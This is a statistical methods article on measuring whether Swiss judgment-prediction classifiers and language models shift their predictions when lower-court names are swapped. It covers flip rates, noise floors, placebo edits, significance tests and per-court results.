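The normalised score is negative whenever the edit lowered the model's confidence in its decision. That suits occlusion, which tests whether a sentence supports the decision, but it suits court names less well. Cases 4 and 5 both have negative scores, −0.02 and −0.01, although the swap moved one towards dismissal and the other towards approval. To recover the direction, a reader has to separate the predicted approvals from the predicted dismissals. The definition also doesn't specify whether "the prediction" is for the baseline text or the altered text. The choice reverses the sign for flipped cases, so case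 1 scores −0.04 on one reading and +0.04 on the other.

### Flips and the threshold

With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, a swap can flip a case only if its effect is at least the case's distance from 0.5. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a version for any number of labels. The label can change only if the gap between the top two raw scores before the swap is no larger than the change in the top score plus the largest change in any other score. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier.

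The same effect can produce very different flip rates, depending on how the baseline confidences are distributed. Suppose a court's name lowers the chance of approval by 0.05 in every case. If the baseline confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 5% of cases between 0.50 and 0.55 flip. If every confidence is either 0.1 or 0.9, no cases flip. If the confidences are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, a quarter of the cases flip. The model's reliance on the name is the same in all three situations.

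For small effects this gives a simple approximation:

$$\text{FR} \approx f(0.5)\times \overline{|e|}$$

Here $f(0.5)$ is the density of baseline confidences at the threshold, measured as the share of cases per unit of probability, and the average effect is taken over the cases near the threshold. If confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density would be 1. In the five-case example, three cases lie within 0.05 of the threshold, which is why an average movement of 2.6 points flips 40% of the labels.

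*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) derives a closely related formula for language models reduced in precision to save memory, where the decision is which word or word fragment comes next. The formula has an extra factor of one half because it uses the size of the gap between the top two options, regardless of which leads. This combines cases from both sides of a tie, which doubles the density.

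Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the flip rate was close to the average amount of probability that moved, with a median ratio of 1.05. For two labels, this amount equals the absolute effect. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) repeats the check on a model that chooses from a fixed set of options and finds a median ratio of 0.92 when compression rounds the model's numbers. The ratio was a poor guide when compression deleted parts of the model, so it can't be assumed to be near 1 in general.

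Those experiments disturbed the model but left the text alone. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) changed only the computing conditions for text classifiers, such as the number format or how many texts the program processes at once. Changes to the arithmetic flipped labels only when the two leading labels were nearly tied. Changes in padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, could alter the positions that some models assigned to the words, and this flipped labels across a wide range of confidence. A new court name also changes what the model reads. The approximation may therefore fail for court names, and a tester should check it by reporting flip rates separately for cases near the threshold and far from it.

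Whether a swap flips a label depends on the chosen threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues report toxicity scores for "I hate" followed by a singer's name: 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. At a threshold of 0.5, all four sentences count as toxic, so no swap flips the label. At 0.75, only the Timberlake and Perry sentences count as toxic, so replacing either name with Swift or Rihanna flips the label.

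To see how much this matters, they varied the threshold and looked at the comments that the model called toxic before the swap, after it, or both. Between 10% and 40% of these were called toxic only once. This share is the Jaccard distance. It leaves out cases that are negative both times, which is useful when positives are rare. For approvals in the five-case example, it is 50%. Adding 95 cases that the model firmly dismisses under either name would cut the flip rate from 40% to 2% but leave the Jaccard distance at 50%.

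It is risky to compare flip rates between models or languages. A model with more extreme confidences will flip less often even if it gives court names the same weight, and the choice of test cases also affects the rate. A flip rate is much easier to interpret if the tester publishes how many baseline texts score within, say, 0.05 of the threshold.

### Results for each court

The mean signed effect over all courts can be zero even when court names bias the classifier. Suppose the names of three courts shift the chance of approval by +0.06, 0 and −0.06, each is the true court equally often, and the tester swaps every name for every other. Each swap's effect is cancelled by that of the reverse swap, so the mean signed effect is zero however strong the bias. The mean absolute effect is 0.08. If some courts are the true court more often than others, the mean signed effect moves away from zero,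 but then it mostly reflects the mix of cases.

Averaging separately for each inserted court solves this. On average, inserting the first court raises the chance of approval by 0.09, inserting the second leaves it unchanged, and inserting the third lowers it by 0.09. These changes are 1.5 times the courts' own contributions because each court is compared only with the other two. A tester can correct for this by including the baseline text as one more version and subtracting the average over all versions of a case from each version's chance of approval. The averages for each court are then +0.06, 0 and −0.06, which are the courts' own contributions.

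Flip rates for single courts are coarser because most German courts in the thesis have only about 22 comparisons, so one flip adds roughly 4.5 percentage points. The name of the Cantonal Court of Lucerne mostly pushed the model towards approval, but the only flip among its 23 comparisons went from approval to dismissal. Baumgartner concludes that the two measures may not always correlate perfectly. One case near the threshold can produce such a mismatch.

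The mean signed effect for a court, preferably in log-odds, is the best measure of whether a model favours or disfavours appeals from that court. But effects in opposite directions for different kinds of cases can cancel, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a signed test will miss them. The mean absolute effect is better for detecting any kind of reliance on the court name, provided the tester knows how large it would be from noise alone. If people act only on the predicted label, the flip rate at the threshold they use comes closest to measuring the practical consequences.

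A low flip rate is weak evidence that a model ignores the name, because the predicted probability can change without changing the label. Anderson and colleagues adjusted a model that predicts urinary tract infections in young children to reduce the influence of race. In one test, the average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by 0.021, but no predicted labels changed. A lawyer who uses the predicted chance of success to decide whether to appeal would notice such changes only if the tester had reported the effects as well as the flips. One row per court with the mean signed effect, the mean absolute effect, the number of comparisons and the number of flips in each direction would be enough.

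## Telling a court effect from noise

Flip rates and mean absolute effects are rarely zero, even for a model that gives the court's name no weight. A language model that writes out its answer may reach a different conclusion when run again on the same text. Any model, even a deterministic one, may also respond to an edit simply because some words have changed. Reruns of the same text measure how often a model's answer changes without any edit. Placebo edits, which change about as much text as a court swap but carry no information about the court, measure how strongly the model responds to changes in wording. The flip rate or effect size in these comparisons is the noise floor, and a tester has to compare the result for court names with it.

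The Swiss classifiers don't choose words at random, so they give the same output every time, apart from small differences in the arithmetic. Nearly all their noise therefore comes from changes in wording. A large language model can choose words at random, so a test on one needs both reruns and placebo edits.

### How often a model contradicts itself

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured rerun noise on appeals. They took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented, and used a language model to condense each one to the facts and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models from 2024 who should win, 20 times per case, at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions,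 GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, and the answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument.

These percentages are much higher than flip rates would be. One different answer in 20 runs makes a question count as unstable, even though only 19 of the 190 pairs of runs (10%) disagree. The cases were also unusually hard, since the judges had split on them. A tester who wants a noise floor for flip rates should count disagreeing pairs, because a flip is also a disagreement between two runs.

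Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for medical agents. A language model made six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patient descriptions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. They ran each description through the whole process ten times, unchanged. Ten runs give 45 pairs, so 16 descriptions with six decisions each give 4,320 comparisons. The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

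The floor varied widely by decision. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so some of that disagreement may come from a vague question. A court prompt would risk the same problem if it left unclear whether a partial approval counts as an approval. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so the disagreement was concentrated in the other 21.

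Across six models the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. A floor measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated disagreement between runs for three of four models running on the researchers' own computer and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. At the same setting, the answers of a model on a commercial server still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer of five runs reduced the main model's floor by 39%.

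If the deployed model samples its answers, running the court test at temperature 0 to avoid reruns tests a different system. At temperature 0, a court name that raises the chance of answering "approval" from 49% to 51% can flip the answer every time, while one that raises it from 10% to 40% may never flip it.

### The floor plus the squared effect

Suppose a language model answers "approval" with probability $p_0$ when it reads the baseline text and $p_1$ when it reads the altered text. These are frequencies over many runs, not the confidence from a single run. Two runs on the baseline text disagree if one says approval and the other dismissal, which can happen in two orders. The floors for the two texts are therefore

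$$f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0) \qquad f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$$

The tester now runs each text once. A flip occurs if the baseline run says approval and the altered run says dismissal, or the reverse:

$$d = p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = p_0 + p_1 - 2p_0p_1$$

The average of the two floors is $p_0 + p_1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2$. Subtracting it from $d$ leaves $p_0^2 + p_1^2 - 2p_0p_1$, which is a perfect square. So

$$d = \frac{f_0+f_1}{2} + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

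If the model approves an appeal in 30% of runs under the true court's name and in 50% under Geneva's, the floors are 0.42 and 0.50, which average 0.46. The squared effect is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the expected flip rate is $0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50$. Changing the court name raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points but adds only four points to the flip rate.

Smaller effects barely change the flip rate. A shift of ten points adds one point, and a shift of five adds a quarter of a point. A few dozen cases are too few to tell such an excess from chance. As Bellibatlu and colleagues stress, a flip rate within the floor is therefore no evidence that the model is fair.

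The formula requires the floors of both texts. A tester who measures only the baseline floor can miss a real effect, because the effect can push the flip rate below that floor. For example, if a model approves in 70% of runs under the true name and 90% under another, the baseline floor is 0.42 but the expected flip rate is only 0.34, because the new name makes the model more consistent as well as more favourable.

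For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are each 0 or 1 and both floors are zero. Every flip then comes from the edit, but the formula cannot separate the effect of the court from the effect of the changed wording.

### Placebo edits

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested how much of an apparent effect is a reaction to wording. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it should not matter, and a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question, changing about the same share of the text, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference well within chance. For a larger model the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, which suggests some reaction to gender, but a much smaller one than the 7.4% alone would imply.

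A placebo edit should change about as much text as the court swap, because larger edits can flip more predictions. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question about patient care rose from 6% to 14%. A court swap changes only about 2% of the words in a Swiss facts section. A placebo that rewrote a whole paragraph would flip so many predictions that a real court effect could be mistaken for noise.

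The sentence about the Zurich High Court in the defamation case allows several placebo edits, none of them perfect.

| Placebo edit | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Respell the same court | "Das Obergericht des Kantons Zürich" becomes "Das Zürcher Obergericht" | One spelling may be rarer in the training texts |
| Add a neutral phrase | "Die folgende Zusammenfassung betrifft eine Beschwerde" ("The following summary concerns an appeal") at the start | Lengthens the text and leaves the name alone |
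| Reword nearby text to the same extent | "verzichtet auf eine Stellungnahme" becomes "sieht von einer Stellungnahme ab" (both mean "declines to comment") | Changes a verb, to which the model may react differently than to a name |
| Insert an invented court | "Das Obergericht des Kantons Brunnwald" | Removes the true court, so it also measures reliance on that name |

Respelling is probably the best of these, since it changes the same words in the same place without changing which court they name. Baumgartner's data may contain some placebo edits of this kind by accident. Wherever the program inserted a case's own court under a second spelling, any change in confidence must be noise.

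Bellibatlu and colleagues used three similar controls in a small pilot with four patients: texts identical to the baseline, texts that mentioned the patient's eye colour, and texts that gave the patient an invented nationality. They count a difference only to the extent that it exceeds the largest difference among these controls. In the pilot, the identical texts changed 5 of 24 decisions, while the largest demographic contrast changed 6. Without the identical reruns, those 6 changes would have looked like a demographic effect. However, the model had declined one of the baseline prompts, and the researchers had reissued it with extra wording, so the supposedly identical comparison contained an accidental edit. A tester should log the exact prompts and check that they match.

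Placebo edits in legal texts need a legal check, because one word can change the law. In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) collected 373 small edits to Quebec statutes that do this, such as replacing "doit" ("must") with "peut" ("may"). On a scale from an identical sentence to an unrelated one, seven common automatic similarity measures moved by only 2% to 4%. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another moved by 67% when applied in both directions. A tester who screens placebo edits with a similarity score alone could therefore let through an edit that turns a duty into a permission, which would set the floor too high and make the test too lenient on the model.

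Reruns cannot replace placebo edits. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions and asked two models three questions about each. Of the 24 combinations of edit, model and question, 14 showed changes larger than rerun noise, but only 2 of those also showed changes larger than rewording caused. The two comparisons used different statistics, which accounts for an unknown part of the drop. Still, a tester who used only reruns would probably have reported several effects that were no larger than the effect of rewording.

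Subtracting the placebo result from the court result works for mean signed effects but not for mean absolute effects. Suppose placebo edits move the confidence up and down with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the court's identity adds independent movements with a standard deviation of 4. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If both movements are normally distributed around zero, the mean absolute effects are about 2.4 points for the placebo edits and 4.0 for the court swaps. The difference is 1.6, but the court alone would produce 3.2. To recover that figure, subtract the squares and take the square root: $\sqrt{4.0^2 - 2.4^2} = 3.2$.

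A tester also needs to know that the procedure can find an effect when there is one. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller of two Llama models changed its answer in 87% of cases, far more often than after rewording. The equivalent for court names is to ask a language model which canton's court decided the case. A classifier that outputs only approval or dismissal can't answer that question, but the tester can train a copy on data in which one court's appeals nearly always succeed and check that the test detects that court's effect.

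### Sign-split means under pure noise

How far noise alone pushes the sign-split means of the Swiss test away from zero depends on its size. If the effects are pure noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, the average of the positive ones is

$$m_+ = \int_0^\infty e\cdot\frac{2}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-e^2/2s^2}\,\mathrm{d}e = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,s$$

(The $e$ with an exponent is Euler's number; elsewhere it is the effect.) By symmetry, the negative ones average about $-0.8s$. With noise of 3 percentage points, the test would report that some swaps raise the confidence by 2.4 points on average and others lower it by 2.4, even though the court's name has no effect. Adding cases does not help, because the two averages converge to $\pm 0.8s$.

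A real effect makes the positive and negative effects asymmetric. If a court's name raises the confidence by half a standard deviation on average, the mean of the positive effects grows to about $1.01s$ and the mean of the negative effects shrinks to about $-0.64s$. The proportion of positive effects rises from 50% to 69%, which is easier to notice than either change in the means.

Noise can also be lopsided, so asymmetry alone doesn't prove a court effect. If a model's confidence in approval is 5%, an edit can lower it by at most 5 points but raise it by up to 95. If a quarter of placebo edits raise the confidence by 6 points and the rest lower it by 2, the sign-split means are +6 and −2, while the mean signed effect is zero. A model that mostly predicts dismissal could easily produce this pattern. The simplest remedy is to report the sign-split means for placebo edits next to those for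 court swaps.

### The spread across many courts

Testers can also summarise a court test by the spread for each case, which is the highest confidence under any court's name minus the lowest. If they compare this spread with the difference between two reruns, they will appear to find bias in almost any model that has some noise.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench* and then calculated its size. Their benchmark gives language models invented profiles of job applicants, loan applicants and patients, each in six versions with names chosen to suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In the draft, the spread of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on the same profile, which they took as a substantial disparity.

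But the spread of six random numbers (highest minus lowest) is usually larger than the difference between two. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected difference between two runs is $1.128\,\sigma$, and the expected spread of six is $2.534\,\sigma$. The ratio is therefore 2.25 even without bias, so nearly all of the 2.4 was an artefact.

The Swiss test has more names than that. The same formula gives these factors for the number of court names in each language:

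| Versions of each case | Expected spread | Ratio to a two-run difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.128\,\sigma$ | 1.00 |
| 6 (AgentFairBench) | $2.534\,\sigma$ | 2.25 |
| 9 (Italian courts) | $2.970\,\sigma$ | 2.63 |
| 13 (German courts) | $3.336\,\sigma$ | 2.96 |
| 16 (French courts) | $3.532\,\sigma$ | 3.13 |

With thirteen courts, then, a spread three times the two-run difference is what noise alone would produce.

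Labels have the same problem. If a model answers "approval" in 10% of runs regardless of the court, two runs disagree 18% of the time. The chance that thirteen runs don't all agree is $1 - 0.9^{13} - 0.1^{13}$, or about 75%. So even if a model ignores courts completely, a study could report that three quarters of appeals "change outcome depending on the court."

Dividing the spread by the factor in the table corrects it if the noise is normal. Morla and colleagues prefer to build the comparison from actual reruns, drawing as many noise values as there are groups and taking their spread, which requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. Of their 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style, 32 had a spread above the uncorrected floor, but only 10 had one above the corrected floor. Most of those 10 came from a model that almost always repeated its scores, which made the floor close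 to zero and the ratio unreliable. A deterministic court classifier would cause the same problem. The floor for such a model has to come from placebo edits, ideally with as many versions of each case as there are courts.

### Significance tests

The simplest test uses only the flips and their directions. Suppose a court's name turns eight predicted approvals into dismissals and two predicted dismissals into approvals. If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 in ten tosses is

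$$p = 2\times\frac{1+10+45}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. Eight flips against two is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, but nine against one ($p \approx 0.02$) is. With five flips or fewer, no result can be significant, even if all go the same way. The test needs only one run per text and no separate estimate of the floor, because rerun noise is equally likely to produce flips in either direction.

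That balance breaks down if the tester chose the cases by their baseline predictions. If the model predicted approval for every case in the set, every flip goes to dismissal, whatever caused it. Baumgartner favoured cases that the model had predicted correctly, so the balance is doubtful there too. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing two inserted courts with each other and leaving out cases from either court. Both texts have then had the same kind of edit, and neither prediction was used to choose the cases.

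The test also needs many cases. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a shift of ten percentage points in every case produced a significant result 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When half the cases shifted up and half down, the test detected the shift only about 5% of the time even with 300 cases, no better than chance.

#### One case, many rows

A court test produces many rows from few cases. The German part of the Swiss set has 351 substitutions but only 27 cases. If one case lies near the threshold, a dozen court names may flip it, and a test that treats these as a dozen independent events will be far too confident. A standard formula shows how much information is lost. With $m$ rows per case and a correlation $\rho$ between rows from the same case, the number of rows is worth only

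$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 13 rows per case and a correlation of 0.5, 351 rows are worth about 50.

Resampling by case, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this. The program draws 27 cases at random from the original 27, allowing repeats, keeps all the rows of each drawn case, and recalculates the result. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval. Yang and colleagues keep each case's placebo and altered versions together in every draw, so the interval applies directly to the difference between them.

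Treating comparisons as independent can greatly change the width of an interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled their 16 patients and got an interval of 5.6% to 11.7% for the floor of 8.7%. Treating the 4,320 comparisons as independent would have given about 7.8% to 9.5%.

#### Shuffling the court labels

A tester can check whether court names matter at all by shuffling them. Each case has one confidence per court name, and if the names have no effect, it doesn't matter which confidence goes with which name. The tester calculates the average confidence for each court and the gap between the highest and lowest averages, then repeatedly shuffles the names within every case and recalculates the gap. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$.

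The shuffling has to stay within cases, because a strong appeal gets a high confidence under every name. Morla and colleagues point out that a test based on the average spread would always give a p-value of 1, because shuffling never changes the highest and lowest confidence within a case. The original court's name should also be reinserted in its standard form, so that every version has been through the same edit.

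In AgentFairBench, this test and the corrected spread gave different results. Four of 34 combinations, all in hiring, showed a consistent order among the groups although their spreads were no larger than noise. Names suggesting White men came last in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Two other combinations had unusually wide spreads but no consistent order. For courts, a consistent order is better evidence of a preference for one over another. A wide spread without a consistent order might mean that a name helps in some cases and hurts in others, or that the noise floor was poorly estimated.

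A significant shuffle test shows only that the classifier does not treat the names as interchangeable. The test would also detect a reaction to the grammatical errors that some French names cause.

#### A model with case and court terms

A regression gives the size of each court's effect. Write $x_{i,c}$ for the log-odds of approval in case $i$ under the name of court $c$:

$$x_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{i,c}$$

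Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the case, $\beta_c$ is the effect of the court's name, and $\varepsilon_{i,c}$ is whatever remains. The court effects add up to zero, so each one is relative to the average court. If every case appears once under every name, $\beta_c$ is that court's average minus the overall average. The regression becomes useful when the table has gaps, for instance because the tester excluded social insurance courts from criminal cases. Simple averages would then mix a court's effect with the strength of the cases it appears in. The standard errors should be clustered by case.

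Regression can also detect effects that barely change the flip rate. Yang and colleagues gave a language model short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly statistically significant effect. But the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after rewording, because the model was so sure of most answers that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed them.

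If the classifier is deterministic, $\varepsilon_{i,c}$ contains no rerun noise. It combines reactions to wording with real differences in a court name's effect from case to case. Separating the two would take several spellings of each court's name rather than one.

#### Testing many courts

A tester who checks thirteen courts separately at the 0.05 level has about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, since $1-0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each court needs a p-value below 0.0038. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05 \times 1/13$, the next with $0.05 \times 2/13$, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%. If the three smallest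 p-values are 0.003, 0.007 and 0.010 and the rest are large, Bonferroni accepts one court and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts three.

The tester should decide which tests to group for multiple-comparison correction before seeing the results. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping afterwards because the original counted some data twice. They reported four significant results under the revised grouping, six under the original and three under a stricter correction.

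A court's name would need at least ten flips, all in the same direction, to pass the Bonferroni level on flips alone. With about 22 comparisons per German court, ten flips would be a flip rate of about 45%, so tests on the log-odds have a better chance of passing.

When testing a language model, a tester can choose between adding cases and adding reruns. Morla and colleagues calculated how often their shuffle test would detect a shift of half a standard deviation of rerun noise in one of six groups. With three runs per case, it would detect the shift 48% of the time using 12 cases and 97% of the time using 36. Fifty cases with two runs each would do equally well with slightly fewer runs in total. For a deterministic classifier, reruns add nothing, so the only way to gain power is to test more cases.

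## What the test found in Swiss judgment prediction

Researchers have published two sets of results from Lower Court Insertion. Baumgartner tested one model per language for her 2022 thesis. Santosh and colleagues, including Baumgartner, tested six kinds of model in a paper presented in May 2024. Both studies used the same altered texts, made from about 73 short appeals. In both, changing the court name typically moved a model's confidence by a few percentage points and flipped less than a tenth of the predictions. But for similar single-language models, most French and Italian flips went in one direction in the thesis and the opposite direction in the paper.

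### Six kinds of model

All six kinds of model in the 2024 paper are versions of BERT that process a text in blocks. The single-language models start from a BERT trained on general text in German, French or Italian. The multilingual models start from XLM-R, which was trained on text in many languages, but each is then trained on court cases in only one language. Santosh and colleagues also trained both kinds with machine-translated cases added. Finally, they trained one XLM-R jointly on cases in all three languages, with and without translations.

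The table shows the average shifts in confidence in approval, in percentage points. The paper's scores are the baseline's confidence minus the altered text's, so positive scores appear here as falls and negative scores as rises.

| Model | German fall | German rise | French fall | French rise | Italian fall | Italian rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | 3.48 | 2.30 | 2.56 | 2.20 | 1.64 | 2.22 |
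| Multilingual | 3.39 | 2.77 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| Single-language + translations | 3.09 | 2.77 | 4.12 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Multilingual + translations | 5.32 | 3.35 | 4.08 | 6.48 | 2.88 | 6.12 |
| Joint | 3.32 | 1.86 | 4.08 | 2.71 | 6.13 | 2.66 |
| Joint + translations | 3.23 | 1.84 | 3.04 | 4.04 | 6.14 | 3.21 |

Two thirds of these averages lie between 2 and 6 points, which Santosh and colleagues call a considerable influence for such a short edit. Some of that influence may be noise, because averaging rises and falls separately gives values above zero even when the court makes no difference.

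The shifts were also very uneven. In 34 of the 36 averages, the standard deviation is larger than the average itself, whereas for normally distributed noise it would be about three quarters of the average. Most swaps therefore barely moved the confidence, and a few moved it a lot. In the single-language Italian model, for example, the rises average 2.22 points with a standard deviation of 7.76. A set of positive numbers with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ must contain at least one value as large as $m + s^2/m$, so at least one court name raised the predicted chance of approval by about 29 points or more. Any edit tends to shift low-confidence predictions more than high-confidence ones, so this unevenness could come from a court effect or from noise.

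The next table gives the flips as a percentage of the 351 German, 391 French and 312 Italian substitutions.

| Model | German to dismissal | German to approval | French to dismissal | French to approval | Italian to dismissal | Italian to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | 2.28 | 0.43 | 3.84 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Multilingual | 1.71 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 2.88 |
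| Single-language + translations | 2.56 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 2.19 |
| Multilingual + translations | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.53 | 3.07 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Joint | 3.13 | 1.99 | 0.51 | 2.56 | 4.92 | 4.24 |
| Joint + translations | 2.85 | 1.99 | 3.07 | 2.32 | 4.09 | 4.83 |

The single-language German model changed 2.28% of its predictions from approval to dismissal, which is 8 out of 351. The multilingual German model with translations changed 16 to dismissal and 9 to approval. However, 15 of the 36 rates don't match any whole number of changed predictions. For example, 0.43% of 351 is 1.5, and the highest rate in the table, 4.92% of 312, is 15.35. A rate of 0.12% is less than half a prediction in both French and Italian. Santosh and colleagues don't explain these figures, so small differences between rates are not worth interpreting.

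All six German models have larger average falls than rises, and more flips to dismissal than to approval. Santosh and colleagues conclude that the German models lean towards dismissal. The agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six were tested on the same 27 cases. They also see a lean towards dismissal in French and one towards approval in Italian, except in the jointly trained models. These trends are less certain, because in two of the Italian models the average rise exceeds the average fall by less than a tenth of a point, and in three other models the averages and the flips point in opposite directions. For instance, the joint model's French confidences fell further on average than they rose, but five times as many French predictions flipped to approval as to dismissal.

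### Accuracy and sensitivity to the court

Santosh and colleagues found that training methods that improved a model's accuracy often also made it more sensitive to the court's name. The next table compares macro-F1 on the full test set with the percentage of predictions that flipped in either direction.

| Model | German F1 | German flips | French F1 | French flips | Italian F1 | Italian flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
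| Single-language | 69.1 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 4.9 | 67.8 | 1.3 |
| Multilingual | 67.9 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 0.6 | 65.3 | 3.9 |
| Single-language + translations | 70.5 | 2.8 | 71.2 | 2.1 | 69.2 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual + translations | 68.9 | 7.1 | 71.1 | 4.6 | 69.9 | 6.4 |
| Joint | 68.7 | 5.1 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 70.6 | 9.2 |
| Joint + translations | 70.6 | 4.8 | 71.6 | 5.4 | 71.2 | 8.9 |

The pattern is clearest when translations are added to the multilingual models. Accuracy rose in all three languages, as did every average shift and flip rate. Joint training also produced higher accuracy and more flips in all three languages than training the same multilingual model on one language at a time. Italian changed the most, with macro-F1 rising from 65.3 to 70.6 and flips from 3.9% to 9.2%.

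Other comparisons don't fit the pattern. In German, joint training more than doubled the flips but reduced both average shifts. Adding translations made the single-language French model slightly less accurate and more than halved its flips. It made the single-language Italian model more accurate and nearly doubled its flips, but reduced its average shifts. Adding translations to joint training improved accuracy in every language but, as the researchers acknowledge, had no consistent effect on sensitivity to the court.

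Across the six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and flips is 0.77 in French and Italian and 0.14 in German. With only six models, a correlation of 0.77 has a p-value of about 0.10. A link between accuracy and court sensitivity is therefore plausible in French and Italian but not established in any of the three languages.

Santosh and colleagues suspect that the jointly trained models overfit to correlations between particular courts and outcomes. This doesn't fit the Italian results very well. Seven of the nine Italian court names belong to Ticino, and appeals from Ticino presumably reach the Federal Supreme Court mostly in Italian, so a model can learn little about how they fare from the German and French cases that joint training adds. It can also learn little about them from the cases translated into Italian, which were originally in German and French. *Update SJP (LCI and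 Occlusion)*, ninabaum's proposed update to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, lists 56,631 of these translated cases and 3,072 Italian originals.

The extra cases could have taught the model something about general words in the court names, such as "insurance" or "criminal". Or the model may have become more responsive to the wording of Italian cases in general, including the court names. Placebo edits could have distinguished between these explanations, but neither study used any.

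### Results for individual courts

Baumgartner reports the flips for each court name. The rates range from zero, for five of the 38 names, to 21% for the social insurance division of the Cantonal Court of Vaud. The table shows some courts from the same canton, with counts worked out from her percentages.

| Court | Comparisons | Flips to dismissal | Flips to approval | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
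| Zurich, High Court | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Zurich, Social Insurance Court | 23 | 2 | 1 | 13.0% |
| Bern, High Court | 36 | 1 | 2 | 8.3% |
| Bern, Administrative Court | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Vaud, Cantonal Court | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Vaud, social insurance division | 19 | 2 | 2 | 21.1% |
| Geneva, Cour de justice (short name) | 29 | 0 | 3 | 10.3% |
| Geneva, Cour de justice (full name) | 26 | 0 | 4 | 15.4% |

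The flips are too few to rank the courts. One flip in 22 comparisons, a typical German result, is a rate of 4.5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. Zero flips in 20 comparisons is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The two Vaud courts had zero and four flips out of 19 each, and even that difference gives a p-value of about 0.10 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts. The two Geneva rows are for the same court, yet their rates differ by five percentage points.

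Baumgartner found no clear pattern by canton, region or area of law. Most courts followed the overall trend for their language, which was towards approval in French and towards dismissal in German and Italian. With about 20 comparisons per name, the test could easily have missed a moderate regional effect. For areas of law, she checked whether the courts were spread fairly evenly over criminal, civil and social law, which doesn't show whether the effects differed between these areas.

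She also cites the Federal Administrative Court, the only court on both the French and the Italian list, as a name with opposite effects in two languages. In her discussion, she writes that it pushed French predictions towards dismissal and Italian ones towards approval. But her flip counts lean the other way, with two flips to approval and one to dismissal in French, and a single flip to dismissal in Italian. Her results chapter also lists the court among the French names that favour approval. Four flips are too few to give either reading much support.

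#### How few cases may be behind the flips

A few borderline cases could explain why most courts followed the trend for their language. The best example is the Italian results, which contain 13 flips, all from approval to dismissal. Six court names have one flip each, and the Ticino insurance court has none. Ticino's criminal appeal court has three and the civil chamber of its appeal court has four, but the program seems to have inserted these two names several times per case under different spellings. A single appeal from the insurance court that flipped to dismissal under every other name would produce exactly this pattern.

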